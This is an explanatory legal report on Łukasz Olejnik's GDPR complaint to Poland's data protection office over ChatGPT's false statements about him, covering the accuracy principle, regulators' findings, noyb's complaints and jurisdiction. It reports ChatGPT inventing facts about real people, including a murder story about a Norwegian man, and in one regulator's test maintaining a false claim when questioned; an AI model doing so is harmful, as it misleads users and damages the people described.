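OpenAI could base another defence on its explanation to Olejnik that ChatGPT predicts likely words. Under Article 5(1)(d), accuracy is judged with regard to the purposes of the processing. If the purpose is to produce plausible text, a plausible but false sentence may be accurate enough.

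The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce accepted part of this in its May 2024 report. According to the law firm William Fry's summary, *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*, it acknowledged that the purpose of the processing is to train the model, not to provide accurate information. Because users might still take "made up" output as fact, the taskforce wanted OpenAI to explain how ChatGPT generates text and how unreliable it can be. But it wrote that these explanations are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The law firm Ashurst reads the report as also calling for technical measures to prevent or correct inaccurate output.

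The taskforce does not accept probability or warnings as a complete defence, but its view doesn't settle Olejnik's case. iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* reports that the findings were a "common denominator" among the national authorities. The taskforce also left open how much correction is enough.

The Canadian regulators looked more closely at what people use ChatGPT for. They reasoned that a wedding speech needs less accuracy than an assessment of a job applicant, and noted that OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to support such assessments if a human reviews them. Someone who asks for a biography, as Olejnik did, generally wants facts, so OpenAI can't easily argue that ChatGPT's purpose is only to generate likely text.

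The investigators also tested ChatGPT's warnings about errors. A notice that ChatGPT could make mistakes appeared at the bottom of the screen, but it was in small grey type and away from the answer. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly stated that an academic had taken part in a research project and maintained the claim when the investigators questioned it. In OpenAI's own evaluations of nine subject areas, 20% to 50% of answers were inaccurate, depending on the model and subject. OpenAI had never measured accuracy for questions about people, so it could not warn users how often those answers were wrong.

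The federal and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had breached their accuracy rules. The British Columbia regulator found a breach only where someone had used the output to make a decision about a person or had disclosed it to another organisation. The Quebec regulator found no breach, because Quebec's law requires accuracy only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about the person, and there was no evidence of this. The GDPR's accuracy principle has no such condition, so the federal and Alberta regulators' reasoning is more relevant to Olejnik's complaint.

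A better warning might have stopped someone from believing in the 2020 paper, but it would have left the false sentence in place. Article 16 gives Olejnik a right to have that sentence corrected, and a general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't correct it.

### The noyb complaints

The Vienna-based campaign group noyb has brought two similar complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth and access to personal data. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Olejnik received nearly the same answer, but the error in the Austrian case is easier to judge because a date of birth has one correct value. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the case reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission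 (DPC) in January 2025. It was still pending in late 2025.

The second complaint concerns a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. No one had ever accused him of a crime, but the reply mixed the false story with his correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb (2025) alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d) alone, which Gawronski left off his closing list. It asks Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggests a fine.

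Like Olejnik's complaint, noyb's distinguishes restriction from correction. It asks for a temporary restriction of Holmen's data during the investigation, as well as a permanent fix. According to heise online, ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story, which noyb attributes to web search. According to noyb, the DPC had become the lead authority for this case too by June 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

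## How the case proceeded in Poland

In the complaint, Gawronski asked UODO's President to do three things:

1. open administrative proceedings about OpenAI's processing of Olejnik's data
2. order OpenAI to honour his rights of access and rectification
3. make OpenAI submit its DPIA for ChatGPT.

Olejnik did not ask for a fine. The English text of the complaint is dated 29 August 2023, but the Polish text by Gawroński on Olejnik's website is dated 25 August. The November 2023 supplement refers to a complaint of 29 August, so the Polish file may be a slightly earlier version.

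### What UODO can order

Article 58 of the GDPR lists the powers of a data protection authority. These are the ones most relevant to Olejnik's complaint.

| Power under Article 58 | Possible use against OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Demand information | Obtain the DPIA and answers about training data |
| Issue a reprimand | Record a past breach without requiring anything more |
| Order a controller to comply with a person's request | Require a full answer to Olejnik's access request |
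| Order rectification or erasure | Require OpenAI to correct the false passage |
| Order a controller to bring its processing into line with the GDPR | Require a working correction procedure for everyone |
| Limit or ban processing | Stop OpenAI from using certain data |
| Impose a fine | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching people's rights |

UODO decides which measure to impose. It could fine OpenAI, even though Olejnik didn't request a fine, or it could find a breach and issue only a reprimand.

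UODO's decisions in ordinary cases give some idea of what to expect. Its annual report to parliament, *Sprawozdanie z działalności Prezesa Urzędu Ochrony Danych Osobowych w roku 2024* (2025), describes a patient who told a medical provider that his name had changed. The provider left his old middle name on file until after he complained to UODO, which found a breach of the accuracy principle and issued a reprimand. In another case, a school refused to give a father video footage of his child's accident. UODO ordered the school to provide a copy of the child's data from the footage after protecting the privacy of the other people in it.

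UODO doesn't always side with complainants. When a mother objected that a clinic still held her adopted child's old identity number, UODO refused her request because the older medical records were an accurate history of the child's treatment.

All three cases concerned a record that someone could open and read, and in the first the provider only had to delete a name. An order to correct ChatGPT would need a different test of compliance, such as whether ChatGPT has stopped attributing the invented paper to Olejnik. If ChatGPT no longer makes that error, UODO might reprimand OpenAI for the delay, as it did the medical provider.

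### Why Olejnik filed in Warsaw

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule in Article 56, if a company processes data across several EU countries, the authority where it has its main establishment leads the case. Many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin, so Ireland's DPC handles many of the largest GDPR cases. A person can still complain to the authority in their own country, but it passes the complaint to the lead authority, which drafts the decision.

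The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. Gawronski accepted that OpenAI had a unit in Ireland, but argued that the American company that had developed ChatGPT, rather than the Irish unit, decided how the service used personal data. If OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU, it had no lead authority there, and UODO could decide the complaint itself.

He relied on a decision of 21 January 2019 in which France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million. Google had its European headquarters in Ireland, but the CNIL found that the Irish company "did not have decision-making powers" over the processing in question. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020. In February 2024 the EDPB took the same view of the law in an opinion the CNIL had requested. It wrote that a company's central administration in the EU counts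 as its main establishment only if it makes the decisions about processing and can have them carried out.

Gawronski's argument was therefore sound, although he describes the Irish unit loosely, calling it both a representative and an organisational unit. A representative is a contact person or firm that a company without an EU office must appoint, whereas an establishment is a real place of business. Gawronski relied on OpenAI having an Irish establishment to show that the GDPR applied at all, but he cited Article 3(2) while quoting Article 3(1). If OpenAI had only a representative in Ireland, the GDPR would still apply under Article 3(2), which covers foreign companies offering services to people in the EU. The one-stop-shop would then be even less relevant, because the "mere presence" of a representative does not trigger it, according to EDPB guidelines on data breaches that Gawronski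 quotes.

Olejnik gives timing as a second reason for not filing in Ireland. He doesn't elaborate, but he probably means that he complained before OpenAI reorganised its European business.

### UODO's statement of September 2023

Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) announced the case about three weeks after the date of the complaint. Jan Nowak, then its President, said in the office's statement that it would ask OpenAI a number of questions so it could conduct the proceedings thoroughly. The office expected a difficult case because OpenAI was outside the EU and even researchers did not yet fully understand ChatGPT. Nowak also said that these were not the first doubts about ChatGPT's compliance, and that the EDPB had set up a group to work on OpenAI.

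His deputy, Jakub Groszkowski, said the allegations raised doubts about OpenAI's "systemic approach" to European data protection principles. UODO would look into these doubts, particularly regarding data protection by design.

In September 2023, UODO had not found that OpenAI violated the GDPR. It had not yet received OpenAI's answers to its questions, and the account of the facts in its statement follows the complaint. Groszkowski's doubts were also based on the allegations. Parts of the statement are easy to mistake for findings because they describe OpenAI's answers to Olejnik as evasive, misleading and contradictory, and say without qualification that OpenAI did not correct the false information.

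UODO's statement is better evidence of how broadly it understood the case. According to the office, Olejnik wanted it to examine whether ChatGPT's whole model of processing personal data complied with the law. This is broader than his three formal requests, which concern his own data and the DPIA. A broad investigation could lead to an order that helps other people with the same problem, but it would take longer than deciding whether OpenAI had answered Olejnik's emails properly.

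### The November supplement

On 24 November 2023, Gawronski sent UODO a supplement under case number DS.523.4800.2023. He welcomed the September statement and adopted its phrase about OpenAI's systemic approach, which suited Olejnik's aim of improving the company's future practice.

Besides the questions about the DPIA and technical remedies, Gawronski suggested that UODO ask OpenAI:

- how it handles requests for information, access and correction
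- whether it has tried to develop a technical way to correct data
- what it does after learning that ChatGPT has generated something false about a person
- whether it tells people when and why a correction is impossible
- which documents show that it considered data protection before releasing ChatGPT.

These questions are useful because most of them call for evidence of what OpenAI did. If OpenAI had studied corrections before April 2023 and found that none worked, its documents would support its answer to Olejnik. If it had never studied them, it would struggle to show that it had taken every reasonable step. Gawronski asked UODO to obtain any such analysis.

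The supplement also describes the right to rectification as a right to correct "data used to train language models". This is confusing because Olejnik had asked OpenAI to correct a sentence that ChatGPT generated, and nobody has shown that the false title was in the training data. The question about false content suggests that Gawronski still wanted the output corrected too, so the phrase is probably just imprecise. UODO also still had the original complaint, which clearly covers output.

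Gawronski proposed that UODO meet and correspond with OpenAI's representatives, with Olejnik and his lawyer taking part. They would discuss the difficulties of applying data protection law to generative AI and ways to overcome them. Olejnik does not mention such a meeting in his later blog post. Gawronski also suggested asking Poland's consumer protection authority for its opinion.

The rest of the supplement describes other authorities' actions. The commissioner in the German state of Hesse had questioned OpenAI in April and then sent another 79 questions, some about whether people could have data corrected or erased. In October the CNIL published draft guidance that listed false content about real people as a risk developers should assess. An international assembly of privacy regulators recommended filters on both prompts and output. These actions made Olejnik's concerns harder to dismiss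 as unusual, though they did not show that OpenAI had broken the law in his case.

### OpenAI's move to Ireland

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI made its Irish company the controller for users in the European Economic Area. From then on, OpenAI could use the GDPR's one-stop-shop, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) as its lead authority. By then, Poland's data protection authority (UODO) had been handling Olejnik's complaint for almost six months.

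In a 2019 opinion on continuing infringements, the EDPB had concluded that a company that sets up a main establishment in the EU can benefit from the one-stop-shop even if proceedings have already begun. The case can pass to the new lead authority as long as the first authority has not made a final decision. In its May 2024 report, the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce said that national authorities could continue investigating what OpenAI had done before 15 February 2024, while the one-stop-shop covered its later processing.

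It is therefore arguable whether UODO or the Irish DPC should decide Olejnik's complaint. OpenAI sent its last email to him in June 2023, and UODO can judge whether the emails answered his requests. But if OpenAI still hasn't given him the information or corrected its records, the breach may be continuing, which would favour the DPC. UODO could avoid the problem by ruling on the 2023 correspondence and leaving the current version of ChatGPT to the DPC. That would be the least useful outcome for Olejnik, because UODO's ruling would not change how ChatGPT works now.

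Italy's authority divided its own case in roughly this way. It fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision of 2 November 2024, published on 20 December, and sent the file to the DPC to examine any continuing infringements. It also ordered a six-month information campaign to explain how ChatGPT works and how OpenAI collects data for training, according to The Decoder's *Italy fines OpenAI €15M over ChatGPT privacy concerns*. The authority found that OpenAI had no legal basis for processing personal data, had failed to report a data breach and did not properly check users' ages. Chiara (2025) lists the provisions it found OpenAI had breached, including four that Olejnik also relies on: Article 5(1)(a) on lawful, fair and transparent processing, Article 5(1)(d) on accuracy, Article 12 on clear communication and Article 25(1) on data protection by design. The list does not include Articles 15 and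 16, so the Italian decision gives little indication of whether OpenAI handled Olejnik's own requests properly, and it does not bind UODO. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

If Olejnik's complaint went to Dublin, he would probably wait longer. UODO reported in 2025 that most of the complaints it had passed to other authorities were still pending. It also noted a rise in cross-border complaints about AI, including large language models.

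UODO can sometimes act locally after handing over a case. In 2024 a businessman and his wife complained about false advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with faked images. UODO passed the complaints to the DPC but also ordered Meta, which owns both platforms, to stop showing the advertisements in Poland for three months. It used Article 66, which allows temporary measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Meta challenged the orders but withdrew after four defeats in the court of first instance, according to Witowski (2026), in *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych*, an interview with UODO's current President. Such urgent measures would be much harder to justify for a wrong paper title.

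### The decision expected in 2025

Mirosław Wróblewski succeeded Nowak in January 2024. In an interview reported on 20 May 2025 by MLex, a regulatory news service, he said UODO would decide in the coming weeks whether ChatGPT had violated EU data protection law (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). He was presumably referring to the case that Olejnik's complaint had started.

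Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no decision. They did not cover Polish court records, and UODO may have decided the case without announcing it.

Wróblewski's summary for the following month, UODO's *Podsumowanie miesiąca* (2025), covers fines on a hospital and a local welfare centre but not a decision on OpenAI. When Witowski asked him in January 2026 about the most important cases of his first two years, he spoke about Meta's advertisements, banks that kept data about former customers, and video surveillance, but not OpenAI. UODO's *Report on the activities of the President of the Personal Data Protection* (2026), a summary of its work in 2025, gives a total of 32 fines worth PLN 64.4 million, without mentioning OpenAI.

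A large fine on OpenAI would have been widely reported, so UODO probably did not impose one in 2025. A reprimand, an order limited to Olejnik's data or a transfer to Ireland could have attracted much less attention. A case can also end without a ruling on the allegations. Olejnik's blog post about the complaint does not report an outcome.

### Caseload and remedies against delay

UODO received almost 7,000 complaints in 2023, 8,056 in 2024 and 12,827 in 2025. It issued 2,020 decisions in individual complaint cases in 2025. UODO blames delays on the growing number of complaints and on a budget that limits how many people it can employ to handle them. These constraints probably explain part of the wait in Olejnik's case, along with the technical questions and OpenAI's move. They explain the delay after May 2025 less well, because Wróblewski thought then that a decision was only weeks away.

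Article 78(2) of the GDPR lets a person go to court if an authority does not handle their complaint, or does not tell them about its progress or outcome within three months. The authority doesn't have to decide the case in that time, and a letter saying that the investigation continues may be enough.

Polish law also lets a complainant challenge slow proceedings. An authority should normally decide even a complicated case within two months, but delays outside its control don't count, so UODO could exclude time spent waiting for OpenAI's answers. The complainant first sends the authority a formal reminder and can then bring an action in the Provincial Administrative Court in Warsaw. The court can find that UODO was inactive or took too long, set a deadline for a decision, fine UODO or award the complainant money. It would normally leave UODO to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

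People brought 51 such actions over complaint cases in 2024. In 14 of the final judgments UODO received that year, the Warsaw court found inactivity or excessive delay, and in 16 a claim of inactivity failed. The Supreme Administrative Court ruled four times each way. Some of these judgments must concern actions from earlier years, but they suggest a complainant has a reasonable chance of winning.

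The court can be fairly quick. In *II SAB/Wa 826/25* (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie, 2026), a case brought by someone else, it received the action in September 2025 and found UODO's President inactive in February 2026. Olejnik could have used the same remedy, though there is no public sign that he did. Wróblewski's prediction of May 2025 would have helped him argue that UODO no longer had a reason to wait.

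He could also sue OpenAI directly. Article 79 lets him do so without waiting for an authority's decision, in the EU country where the controller has an establishment or where he usually lives. A court could order OpenAI to answer his access request or correct the data. But Olejnik would have to pursue the case himself, without UODO's power to demand the DPIA, and a judgment about his own data might do little to help anyone else.
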